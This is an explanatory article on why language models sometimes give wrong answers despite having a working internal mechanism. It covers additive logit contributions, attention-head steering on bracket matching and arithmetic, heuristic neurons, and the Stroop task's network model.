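# When a language model holds both a correct and a flawed mechanism: what decides which one controls the output

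## How several mechanisms in one model can compete over the same answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a score for every possible next piece of text. The piece with the highest score usually comes next. Many parts of the network contribute to these scores, and different parts sometimes raise the scores of different answers. A model therefore sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it contains a working mechanism for finding the right one, because other parts raise the wrong answer's score by more. People face a similar conflict in the Stroop task, where they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

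*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CodeLlama-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model for programming, could close the brackets in unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(str(str(454`, which needs four closing brackets. The model closed them correctly 87% of the time. The paper also examined each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (a type of component explained below) to see which number of closing brackets it ranked highest. Head 0 in layer 30, or L30H0, ranked the right number highest almost every time, whether the line needed one, two, three or four. The head's test was easier than the model's, because the head only had to rank the right number above the three others, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. Still, L30H0 ranked the right number highest on most of the lines that CodeLlama got wrong.

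### From text to a margin

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or runs of punctuation. CodeLlama has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so it can finish the line above by choosing a single token from `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`. For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

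Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. The most relevant difference here is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its rival. For single tokens, this equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because both probabilities are divided by the same total, which cancels out. The margin is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 2 nats means that the correct answer is about seven times as probable as its rival (Gao and Gao, 2026, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*). A negative margin means that the rival is more probable. If there are several wrong candidates, the rival is the one with the highest logit.

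The model computes the logits from a vector, a long list of numbers that it builds up layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this vector the residual stream. At each position in the text, the stream starts as a vector that represents the token there. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. No layer overwrites what earlier layers added, but a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added.

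Attention heads and feed-forward neurons are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight and copies a transformed mixture of the information there to the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions is separate from what the head writes, so a head can give the right positions the most weight and still write the wrong information. A feed-forward neuron works within a single position. It has a fixed vector, which is multiplied by a positive or negative coefficient that depends on the input, and the model adds the result to the stream.

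To get the logit of a token, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a vector that belongs to that token. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, and so the margin splits up in the same way as the stream does. Write h₁ to hₙ for the outputs of the components (counting the starting vector as one of them), and d for the correct token's vector minus the rival's:

margin = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) · d = h₁ · d + h₂ · d + … + hₙ · d

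Each term on the right is one component's contribution. The sign of the total decides which of the two answers is ahead.

This is a first approximation. Before the last step, most models rescale the final vector to a standard size (layer normalisation), and the scaling factor depends on all the contributions together. Researchers usually hold the factor fixed at its value in the run. The contributions then add up to nearly the exact margin. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), their sum was 0.04 logits above the exact margin of 4.31. The sum is less accurate at predicting the effect of removing a component, because removal also changes the factor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the contributions of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with the true direct effects of removing them. The contributions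 differed from those effects by 49% on average. The error fell to zero in a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation. Components also respond to one another's output, so their effects don't simply add.

### The sum at work

A reliable component can lose to many weaker, less reliable ones. Suppose one sound head, which reliably favours the right answer, adds +3.0 to the margin, while ten faulty heads, which are right only on some prompts, add −0.4 each on this one. If nothing else contributes, the total is 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0 and the wrong answer wins, even though the sound head's contribution is more than seven times as large as any faulty head's. If these were the only two possible answers, the correct one would have a probability of about 27%. Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 would raise its contribution to +4.5 and the total to +0.5, so the correct answer would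 win with a probability of about 62%.

With the same numbers, the components responsible can be hard to find. Removing one faulty head brings the margin to −0.6, and removing a second brings it to −0.2. The answer changes only when a third is removed. A researcher who removed each of the eleven heads separately, and recorded only whether the answer was right, would see no difference in any run.

Real models vary in how many components contribute to an answer. In CodeLlama, a few heads supply most of the push towards the right bracket token. Gao and Gao studied a different task, in which the prompt shows sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" and the model has to label a new sentence. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads. In cases like that, groups of components compete over the answer.

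A real sum can be followed from start to finish only in a tiny model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a model with a single layer and no normalisation, and looked at how it completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the correct token after "IN" is "E". Three paths lead to the output: one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the feed-forward layer. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the feed-forward path "ATION". But "E" is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three, and it has the highest total.

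They also found a strong connection in this model from "IN" to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. In ACETYLCHOLINE, the other paths outweigh it. A correct run can therefore contain harmful contributions, so finding one in a failed run doesn't explain the failure without evidence that it was large enough to cause it.

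### Tools for measuring contributions

The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer to logits as if it were the final vector, which gives a ranking of tokens at that depth. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) applied it to CodeLlama, which has 32 layers. On lines that needed two closing brackets, the correct token typically ranked first from layer 25. On lines that needed three or four, it ranked first only in the final layers.

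Direct logit attribution applies the same conversion to each component's output, which gives the separate terms of the sum above. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) further splits a head's contribution by the earlier tokens from which the head took information.

Both tools measure the correlation between a component's output and an answer without changing the run. This correlation can mislead in two ways. A head may line up with the right answer on every prompt but contribute so little that the outcome would be the same without it. Or an early head may have almost no direct effect on the answer but be indispensable because a later head depends on its output.

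To show cause, a researcher has to change something inside the model and watch the output. Ablation removes what a component contributes, by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

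1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen state with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the normal run.
4. Repeat for each of the other components of interest.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", the chosen state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so those features stay fixed. Ablation lacks this control because it removes everything the component contributes.

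The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the state is necessary. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the answer alone, corrupting either one by itself leaves the answer intact, so a researcher who tried only this direction could conclude that neither mattered. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a patch may also carry correlated information that the researcher did not intend to copy, or create internal states unlike any that arise in normal use.

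Steering changes the model's activity while it runs, for example by multiplying a head's output or adding a vector to the residual stream. Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of chosen heads by factors between 1.1 and 2.0. Gao and Gao added vectors at their ordinary strength in the model and compared their effect with that of random vectors of the same size. Steering shows that changing a component can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence of the component's role at its ordinary strength, especially when the change is large.

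The choice of metric also affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) advises against using probability as the metric, because it can miss components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda add that an increase of 2 in a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. The margin between the right and wrong answers' logits avoids both problems, but if the wrong answer is well ahead, any damage that makes the model less certain in general will also raise the margin. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

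### What makes a mechanism sound or faulty

A mechanism is a set of components that work together to get from input to output in one particular way. It is sound if it favours the correct output across the range of inputs the task covers, and faulty if it favours the correct output on some of those inputs but a wrong one on others.

Miller and colleagues compared two attention heads in CodeLlama that clearly illustrate a sound mechanism and a flawed one. Both heads, L30H0 and L27H24, attend mostly to the innermost function call that is still open. L30H0 favours the number of closing brackets still missing, while L27H24 favours two regardless of how many are missing. L27H24 is therefore among the most helpful heads when the answer is two, but it counts against the right answer when the answer is three or four. It would look sound on a test containing only lines that need two brackets.

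Whether a mechanism is correct or flawed depends on the task as well as on the range of inputs. Suppose a mechanism copies answers from the prompt, and the prompt falsely states that the Colosseum is in Paris. The same components can then produce a correct answer when the question is where the Colosseum is according to the prompt, and a wrong answer when the question is where it really is.

A component can lower the margin without being faulty. In the labelling task, Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that work against whichever label appeared most recently in the prompt. Removing them nearly tripled the margin but also left the model biased towards the most recent label.

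### Three kinds of failure that look the same from outside

A model may give a wrong answer because it has no sound mechanism for the task, because other mechanisms outweigh the sound one, or because the particular prompt does not engage the sound one. The output can be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart takes measurements inside the model.

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, had 0% accuracy on lines that needed three or four closing brackets. After Rai and colleagues scaled up ten of its attention heads, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Scaling only amplifies what a head already computes, so the model seems to have already had a sound mechanism that other mechanisms outweighed. Accuracy on lines that needed one or two brackets stayed almost perfect, so the scaling probably didn't just make the model favour longer runs of brackets.

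They tried a similar method on arithmetic, scaling thirty heads, and GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on both addition and subtraction. We would expect this from a model with no sound mechanism for arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that there is none. The ranking may have picked the wrong heads, or the mechanism may need a different kind of intervention. Absence is the hardest of the three to establish, because a search can always miss a mechanism that exists.

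In the labelling task, a mechanism can be present but not engaged. The heads that copy the matching label depend on a signal from earlier layers indicating whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the labels repeated. With the same weights, the copying heads retrieve the right label when labels repeat, but when none does, they attend to the first token instead and neither label gains an advantage.

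A mechanism that is not engaged needs a different remedy from one that is engaged but outweighed. In the invented example, suppose the sound head contributes 0.0 on some prompt because the cue it depends on is missing. The margin is then −4.0, and multiplying the head's output by 1.5 or any other number does not change it. Only a change to the prompt, or to the internal signal the head depends on, could restore its +3.0. Even then, the margin would be −1.0 and the answer would still be wrong.

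## Bracket matching and arithmetic: sound components outweighed by unreliable ones

GPT-2 XL's jump from 0% to nearly 100% came from a larger set of experiments, in which Rai and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to three models with about seven billion. Every prompt consisted of a comment, such as `#print the string 454`, and an unfinished line of code, such as `print(str(str(454`. Miller and colleagues had noticed in their earlier study that, without the comment, the line could just as well continue with another digit. The prompts varied only in the three-digit number and the number of nested `str` calls, which determined whether the line needed one, two, three or four closing brackets. For each number of closing brackets, the researchers used 350 prompts to select components, 150 to tune their method and 150 to test it.

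The table shows each model's accuracy without any intervention. The last column counts the attention heads that favoured the right token on at least 70% of lines at two or more lengths.

| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four | Heads accurate at two or more lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
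| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

Size doesn't explain the failures. GPT-2 XL got every three-bracket line wrong, while GPT-2 Medium, with less than a quarter of the parameters, got 93% right. The number of missing brackets doesn't fully explain them either. Miller and colleagues gave CodeLlama a more varied set of 168 lines, which mixed `str`, `list` and `set` and contained between two and twelve opening brackets. The model got every line right when two or four brackets were missing, but only 76% right when three were. All its errors came on lines with nine to eleven opening brackets, most of which were already closed.

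### Scoring each component

Rai and colleagues examined the components that write directly to the final position, where the model chooses its next token. Using direct logit attribution, they counted a component as correct on a line if it ranked the right token highest among the four bracket tokens. CodeLlama has 131,072 feed-forward neurons, so they kept only those whose fixed vector placed a bracket token among its 50 highest-scoring or 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

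Most of the accurate components were accurate at only one length. In CodeLlama, 27 heads reached 70% accuracy at exactly one length, six at two lengths, and only L30H0 at all four. L30H0 did better than the whole model, which averaged 96%. None of the other six models had a head that was accurate at all four lengths. The closest was L30H16 in GPT-2 XL, which was accurate for one, two and three brackets.

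L27H24 illustrates that accuracy at a single length is a weak sign of competence. Rai and colleagues called a mechanism sound if it was accurate at two or more lengths, which requires it to change its ranking with the input. That threshold is low, and only one component in the study, L30H0 in CodeLlama, covers the whole range of the task.

The same head, L30H0, is already accurate in Llama2-7b, but only for two and three brackets. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, and that training seems to have extended the head's accuracy to the remaining lengths.

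### Noisy promotion

The correctness test doesn't show whether a component also raises wrong answers, so Rai and colleagues added a test of promotion. A component promotes a token if it gives that token at least half the highest logit it gives to any token in the vocabulary, so it can promote several tokens on the same line. Its recall for a token is how often it promotes the token when the line needs it. Its precision is how often the line needs the token when the component promotes it. Half of the lines in each test needed the token, so a component that always promoted it would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

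In CodeLlama and the other models, most components scored low on both precision and recall. A few had high recall, but none had high precision, so even the useful components tended to promote wrong tokens along with the right one. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. The model can still output the right token if the components promote it more than they promote the wrong ones.

A feed-forward neuron can favour at most two of the four bracket tokens over the rest. Its fixed vector puts the tokens in a fixed order, and the input changes only the coefficient that multiplies the vector. A negative coefficient reverses the order, so the neuron can favour either the top token or the bottom one. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has `)` near the bottom of its order and both `)))` and `))))` near the top. Its coefficient averages −1.04 on lines that need one bracket and +1.29 on lines that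 need four, so it helps with both.

The neuron helps only a little, because it can't raise `))))` without raising `)))` too. Suppose its vector gives a logit of 2.0 to `))))` and 1.8 to `)))`. With a coefficient of 1.3, it adds 2.6 to the right token and 2.34 to the rival, so the margin grows by 0.26. If the coefficient stays at 1.3 on a line that needs three brackets, the neuron reduces the right token's margin by 0.26. An attention head doesn't have this limitation, because the direction of its output depends on the information it gathers from other positions and can change from line to line.

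Neither test accounts for the size of a component's output, so together they show that some components are more reliable than others, but not that the unreliable ones were strong enough to cause the errors. Rai and colleagues relied on steering to establish that.

### Boosting the reliable heads

Their method, RASteer, ranks components by reliability and then amplifies the best ones:

1. Group the components by the number of lengths at which they are accurate, with the most general first.
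2. Within each group, sort them by F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), averaged over the four lengths.
3. Multiply the outputs of the top few by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen for each model on the tuning lines.
4. Use the same components and the same factor on every line and at every position.

The last step makes the test harder and more realistic, because in practice nobody tells the model how many brackets a line will need or where they belong.

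Boosting five heads was enough for GPT-2 XL on three brackets. With sixty heads, every model reached about 100% at every length, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Boosting feed-forward neurons had much less effect, and boosting sixty of them made no difference to GPT-2 XL on three brackets. Rai and colleagues suggest that the limit of two lengths makes neurons less effective, and that neurons may also need other components to have an effect.

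To check for side effects, they ran the three largest models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, with twenty heads boosted. CodeLlama went from 30.48% to 29.87% (one fewer problem solved), Pythia from 10.36% to 10.97% (one more), and Llama2 from 11.58% to 17.07% (nine more). Boosting up to sixty heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by between 1 and 1.5 points. A small intervention therefore did little harm to general coding. The Llama2 gain is encouraging, but HumanEval doesn't separate bracket errors from other mistakes, so the gain might not come from better bracket matching.

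Arithmetic gave smaller gains. The prompts consisted of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, and the researchers boosted thirty heads ranked by recall alone. Pythia improved from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 19.91% to 34.75% on division. Llama3-8b, which started out much better, gained six points on multiplication, about two on addition and division, and almost nothing on subtraction. GPT-2 XL gained nothing on addition or subtraction, and its multiplication accuracy stayed at 17.5%.

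### Where boosting fails

RASteer never got GPT-2 Small to close four brackets, and Rai and colleagues could not explain why. GPT-2 Small has only one head that is accurate at four brackets, but so does GPT-2 Medium, where the method worked. The two models' top sixty heads also had similar F1 scores on four-bracket lines, so GPT-2 Small's promotion doesn't seem unusually noisy. This matters for the theory because the measurements that are supposed to identify an outweighed mechanism were similar in a model that steering could repair and one that it couldn't.

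Boosting the ten best RASteer heads brought GPT-2 Medium to about 100% accuracy on four brackets. Accuracy fell to 4% when the researchers also boosted five heads that affect the answer only indirectly, and almost to zero when they boosted ten. They found these indirect heads with activation patching, a baseline method that ranks heads by their effect on the answer through any route. The indirect heads act at earlier positions in the line and pass information to later components, without writing to the output themselves. Amplifying a head that is important for the task can therefore reduce accuracy, because later computations use its output and may not work properly when it is too large.

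The patching baseline did about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, often with different heads. In Pythia, boosting either of two sets of four heads, with no heads in common, brought accuracy on four brackets to about 100%.

### What a successful boost implies

If contributions add up, a successful boost shows that the boosted heads already contributed towards the right answer in the failing run, but the rest of the model outweighed them. Let S be these heads' total contribution to the margin on some line, R the contribution of everything else, and α the boost factor. The model fails before steering, so S + R is negative, and succeeds afterwards, so αS + R is positive. The boost therefore raised the margin by (α − 1)S. Since α is greater than 1, S must be positive, which makes R negative. Since α was at most 2, S must also have been more than half the magnitude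 of R.

This argument holds only if the boosted heads act on the output directly, but many of them also feed later layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and one of its four most general heads, L13H17, is in layer 13, counting from zero. Doubling its output changes the input to the 34 layers above it. The right answer might then come from a change in what those layers do, and the collapse in GPT-2 Medium shows how large such indirect effects can be. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their additive assumption may miss components that suppress noise.

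*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a small example of an intervention that succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. If a researcher copies A's value into B along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The intervention worked through the second number, which is normally zero for both inputs. Scaling a head's output is safer than copying in this respect, because doubling an output of zero still gives zero. But a larger output from an active head could still activate a later component that is normally inactive.

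Because of such cases, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats successful steering as evidence that an internal state influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that such an intervention shows only that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output. Other sets may do the same, as they did in Pythia.

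Rai and colleagues compared their ranking of heads only with the one from patching, but random heads would also have been a useful control. Other papers that made this comparison report mixed results. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), selected heads improved vision-language models' answers to questions about spatial relations, and equal numbers of random heads did not reproduce the gains. In *ChainSearch* (2026), selected heads had no consistent advantage over random ones on a synthetic reasoning task. The control would matter for the arithmetic gains of a few points, though a jump from 0% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

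Removing the unreliable heads would test the claim more directly than boosting the sound ones. Miller and colleagues proposed this for L27H24, the head that always favours two brackets. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) did something similar for multi-step reasoning problems, and removing heads that drive wrong predictions corrected some of the errors. In the corrected runs, 14 of the 15 most important heads also mattered in runs that were correct without intervention. This is better evidence that a working mechanism was already there, because the intervention didn't strengthen it.

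### How much the template decides

Even if the boosted heads did favour the right answer, they may not be sound. The lines for selection, tuning and testing all came from one template and differed only in a number unrelated to the brackets. There were effectively four cases for each model, and the researchers picked heads and a scaling factor that gave the right token in all four. High accuracy on the test lines therefore shows only that the choice works for new numbers. It may not work for other functions, deeper nesting or lines where some brackets are already closed. Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

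The risk differs between models. In CodeLlama, L30H0 favours the right number without steering, and Miller and colleagues found that it also helped on their more varied lines, so it would be hard to explain that head as a product of the template. GPT-2 XL on three brackets is also a reasonable case, since at least three of the five boosted heads were accurate for both two and three brackets.

The case is weaker for four brackets. GPT-2 XL has fifteen heads that are accurate at that length, but fourteen of them are accurate at no other, so they may favour four brackets regardless of the line. The remaining head, L13H17, is accurate at one and four. No head distinguishes four brackets from both two and three, so RASteer amplified a combination of partly reliable heads, chosen partly through the researchers' ranking, which used the correct answers.

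### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

A model may have no reliable mechanism for a task, only a combination of unreliable ones. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule to the numbers and make the answers that fit it slightly more likely. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to whether the first number is even, or to its remainder after division by some number.

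None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 whole numbers. Suppose a second rule favours even numbers, a third favours numbers ending in 8, and a fourth favours the range from 140 to 160. If each rule adds one unit to every number that fits, 158 gets four units and no other number gets more than three. Every rule in this invented example also promotes wrong answers, so this is another case of noisy promotion, but the correct answer still gets the highest total.

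In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the upper half of the model, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of its performance on each arithmetic operation. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a rule they had defined. When they removed every neuron matched to one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Neurons for other rules made up for part of the loss. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number for rules that didn't apply.

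They also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the failures. But those neurons raised the right answer's logit by slightly less in total. This fits the additive picture but doesn't quite confirm that faulty components outweighed sound ones. The comparison covered only the right answer's logit, and the margin also depends on how much the same neurons raised competing answers' logits.

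Nikankin and colleagues doubted that steering could do much for arithmetic, and suggested that better performance might require changes to training or architecture. RASteer's small gains on Llama3-8b are consistent with this. Pythia's result on multiplication shows that reweighting can help a weaker model, though Pythia still got two-thirds of the answers wrong.

Some arithmetic errors have a different cause. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. The three formats shared a core of important neurons. Copying these neurons' activity from a successful run in code or words into a failed run in symbols repaired more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication.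 Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

In those failures, the neurons that could produce the answer were in the wrong state, and doubling their output would not have helped much because it would only have amplified that state. The repair copied activity from a run on the same numbers, so that activity may have carried the answer itself. The repair shows that the shared neurons can deliver a right answer, but it doesn't show what kept them from reaching the right state on their own.

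### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Comparing two quantities is simple enough to set partial rules directly against the exact one. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen and Olmo models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact rule can be written with logarithms to base 10, where r stands for the number and s for the size of the unit in metres:

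(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

If the sum is positive, the left quantity is larger. Here the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so the sum is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger, although the numbers alone would give the wrong answer.

Qwen3-4B-Base was right 75–79% of the time when the two quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, and essentially always when one was ten to a hundred times the other. The researchers then looked for a formula that predicted how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other, and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that a formula explains. For metric lengths, the exact rule had an R² of 0.69, while a cruder formula based only on which number was larger and which unit was larger had an R² of 0.82. On near ties, the exact rule's R² was 0.02 and the cruder formula's was 0.76.

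These straight-line fits could understate how well the exact rule works if the model's preference levels off for large differences, so Sasaki and colleagues also tried curved fits. With an S-shaped curve, the exact rule did slightly better than the two separate differences over all examples (0.83 against 0.82), but on near ties it still reached only 0.09, against 0.73. The evidence for partial rules therefore comes mostly from close comparisons, where the number and the unit favor opposite answers unless the units are the same.

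The researchers also copied parts of the models' internal states between prompts. They took the part that seemed to encode the difference between the numbers from one prompt and the part that seemed to encode the units from another, and inserted both into a third. In one set of matched tests, the answer changed as predicted 89% of the time, compared with 81% when they treated each quantity as a single length on a common scale. Chance was 50%. This supports the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately. It is less informative about how crudely the model combines them, because the predictions came from adding the two differences, which is the exact rule.

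### Whether there is one sound mechanism to find

The quantity example shows that a sum can be reliable even when none of its parts is. Comparing the numbers alone is unreliable, and so is comparing the units alone. Adding the two comparisons at full precision and with equal weight always gives the right answer, but using the wrong weights or only the signs produces systematic errors.

Researchers disagree about which description suits arithmetic in general. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into two camps. One cites the complete algorithm that researchers reverse-engineered from small models trained on modular addition, along with signs of similar methods in larger models. The other holds that correct answers come from a bag of heuristics. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found something in between. Separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits largely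 independently, and other parts of the model seem to handle carrying. No group can add two numbers alone, though each may be reliable for its own digit.

The correct and flawed mechanisms may also not be clearly separate. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied a number-comparison error that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made only in certain prompt formats. Any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads in one layer were enough to fix it. Correct and incorrect runs shared 40% to 60% of their internal features, and the paper concludes that the error came from how the model coordinated shared components, not from a separate faulty circuit.

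L30H0 is the best candidate for a single sound component, though it is only the last step of a longer computation and relies on earlier layers for information about which call is still open. It favours the right answer on most of the lines that CodeLlama gets wrong, so it is reasonable to say that something reliable was outweighed in that model. For GPT-2 XL on four brackets, and for much of arithmetic, it is safer to say that the model had useful parts but weighted them wrongly. Choosing one set of weights on simple lines and testing it on lines with a different structure would help to distinguish the two cases.

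Sasaki and colleagues point out that an exact method and a set of heuristics can also coexist. They gave similar questions to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose the second. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted the units, but wrote as well that the second was a tiny fraction of a millimetre and the first was "way larger".

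## The Stroop effect and the network model that explains it by pathway strength

The bracket and arithmetic experiments show that some components can outweigh others, but not what makes a component strong or how an instruction could let a weaker one control the output. Psychologists have studied both questions with the Stroop task since J. R. Stroop described it in 1935, and researchers now also give versions of it to language models. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) explains the human results with a small neural network in which practice makes one chain of connections stronger than another, and attention changes how responsive each chain is.

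### The task and its results

The participant sees a colour word in coloured ink and has to either read the word aloud or name the ink colour. On a congruent trial the two match, as when RED appears in red ink. On an incongruent trial they conflict, as when GREEN appears in red ink. Control trials remove the competing information, for example by showing a row of red Xs when the task is to name the ink colour.

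People read a colour word in about 350–450 ms and name a colour in about 550–650 ms. A word that names a different colour from its ink usually delays naming the ink colour by about 100 ms, which psychologists call interference. A matching word speeds it up by only 20–50 ms, which they call facilitation. The ink colour has almost no effect on how fast people read the word.

### Why speed alone doesn't explain it

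One simple explanation is a race between reading and colour naming. Reading is faster, so the word's name is ready first and helps or hinders colour naming. The colour's name is ready too late to affect reading.

If the difference in speed between reading and colour naming explained the interference, giving the colour a head start should make it interfere with reading. Glaser and Glaser tested this in 1982 by showing a patch of colour up to 400 ms before the word, about twice the usual difference in speed. A conflicting colour still did not slow reading. Slowing reading down doesn't remove the usual interference either. Roelofs (2003), in *Goal-Referenced Selection of Verbal Action*, cites a 1984 experiment in which Dunbar and MacLeod showed words upside down or backwards. Reading then took much longer than colour naming, but the words interfered with colour naming almost as much as before.

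Another traditional explanation divides mental processes into automatic ones, which are fast and need no attention, and controlled ones, which are slow and voluntary. On this view, reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled. Cohen and colleagues objected that colour naming can look automatic or controlled, depending on the task it competes with. They proposed that reading and colour naming use the same kind of process, which is only stronger for one than for the other.

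### How the network works

The network consists of units with activations between 0 and 1, joined by weighted connections. It has two pathways, one for the ink colour and one for the word. Each pathway has an input unit for red, an input unit for green and two intermediate units. Both pathways end at the same two response units, "red" and "green". Each input raises the matching response and lowers the other by the same amount.

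The network also has two task demand units, one for naming colours and one for reading words, which represent the participant's knowledge of the instructions.

On every cycle, the network goes through four steps:

1. Each unit adds up its input. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit j, then netⱼ(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t)wᵢⱼ, plus a constant called the bias.
2. The unit averages this sum over time: avgⱼ(t) = τ·netⱼ(t) + (1 − τ)·avgⱼ(t − 1). A small τ makes the unit respond slowly, so that activation builds up over many cycles.
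3. The logistic function turns the average into an activation: aⱼ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−avgⱼ(t))).
4. A counter for each response collects evidence. It adds a random amount whose mean is 0.1 times the difference between that response's activation and its rival's. The first counter to reach 1.0 determines the response, and the number of cycles stands for the response time.

The logistic curve is steep around a net input of zero and flat far from it, so the same input changes a unit's activation much more in the middle of the curve than at the ends. Attention in the network works by moving units along this curve. Every intermediate unit has a bias of −4, which normally keeps it in the flat part. When the colour-naming unit is on, it adds 4 to the net input of both intermediate units in the colour pathway, which cancels the bias. This makes the pathway more responsive but carries no information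 about which colour is present, because both units get the same amount.

### How practice makes a pathway stronger

Cohen and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, which compares the output with the right answer and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. On each pass through the training set, the network saw every word pattern but saw each colour pattern with a probability of 0.1, so it practised reading about ten times as much as colour naming. No pattern contained both a word and a colour, so any interference would have to come from what the network had learned about each separately.

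After training, the weights from the input units to the intermediate units were 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colours. The weights from the intermediate units to the response units were about 2.5 for words and 1.3 for colours. Ten times as much practice made the word pathway's output weights only about twice as strong as the colour pathway's.

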